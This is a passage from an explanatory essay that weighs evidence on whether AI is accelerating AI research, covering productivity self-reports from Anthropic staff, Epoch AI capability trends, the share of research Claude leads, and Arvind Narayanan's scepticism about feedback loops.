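If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, a METR researcher, did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Part of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI researchers do not speed up. If software and compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, software's contribution would have to triple to raise the total from two units to four without faster compute growth. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

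Better software requires experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, so progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough guess is that about 10 times as much labour is currently needed. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

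The calibration required a twelvefold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, but the internal models are probably better than Opus 4.8, so the reported gain was probably spread over more points. If they score 10 points higher, productivity has risen by an average of about 10% per point since February 2025. Over the last 10 points, the reported gain would have grown from 4 times to 12 times, or 11% per point. Both rates are below the 15% threshold. If the internal models score only 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, the recent rise is about 16% per point, just above the threshold.

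This comparison relies on two sets of self-reports, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. It also relies on the assumption that research effort rises as much as personal productivity. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, tripling labour would multiply research effort by only 1.7, and the recent figure would fall to between 5 and 8% per point. So the reports from Anthropic's staff do not show that the feedback has become self-sustaining, even if they are accurate.

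### Trends across the industry

The acceleration is less obvious in data from other companies. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which covers models from all developers, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous best and above the earlier trend. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon also found a nearly straight trend in capability, with the newest model above it.

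One model above a trend line may be the start of an acceleration or a single good release. The result also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI repeats its test for acceleration on four versions of the data. One version includes only models that beat every earlier model, and another includes only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A straight line on the index reflects exponential growth in the inputs. According to the calibration, a developer with unchanged algorithms would need to increase its training compute about ninefold every year to gain 14 points a year. Actual training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms have accounted for the rest.

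### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If Claude finished its 26% share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The total effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they still lead, or smaller, if people spend the time they save checking what Claude did.

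On Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation is still at 0%. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that even fully automating individual tasks would cause a sudden change. He expects people to keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code, but teams release software only moderately faster and the benefits for users remain unclear. A similar gap may exist at Anthropic, where engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding had taken half of an engineer's time and the other work had not sped up, even instant coding would only have doubled the engineer's output.

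Narayanan also warns that researchers who all use similar AI models may end up with similar ideas, so that each person produces more while the field advances more slowly. His software precedent is good evidence against inferring the pace of progress from lines of code or shares of work. It is weaker evidence against METR's result, because METR measured how much the models improved, not how much work Claude did. Narayanan's argument still applies to work that is hard to specify, which METR's benchmarks largely leave out.

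### Why the findings fit together

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably while other inputs are growing. Suppose AI did raise research effort fourfold in the 14 months before April 2026, which is 3.3-fold per year. People and chips were already raising it threefold a year, so research effort would have grown almost tenfold a year in total. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly double the growth rate from people and chips alone. If *r* is 1, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would eventually double too. Training compute would keep growing at its old rate, so overall capability would improve about 1.5 times as fast.

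All this happens with a rise of only 9% per point. But AI gained those points partly because companies trained it with four to five times as much computing power every year. If companies stopped adding chips and people, AI would gain points more slowly, research effort would grow more slowly, and the acceleration would fade.

A straight trend for the industry can also hide a strong contribution from AI. Steady progress in the chip industry took more and more researchers. If AI research can no longer hire enough people to sustain its progress, AI may be making up the difference. Progress would then slow without AI's help, even though no acceleration appears in the data.

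The findings also cover different companies and kinds of work. METR's figure of 1.9 is for one company's models on well-specified tasks. METR also surveyed discoveries and found no clear acceleration in public optimisation records, but those records are weak evidence about the pace of work inside Anthropic.

Timing explains some of the remaining differences. The calibration combines an estimate of algorithmic progress from 2024 with a survey from April 2026, while METR's data run to October. Research also takes time to affect a finished model, and this delay is part of the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If Claude found a better training method in August 2026, Anthropic would still have had to test it, train a model with it and evaluate the result. Benchmark scores up to October therefore mainly reflect research from the spring or earlier, when Claude led a much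 smaller share of the work.
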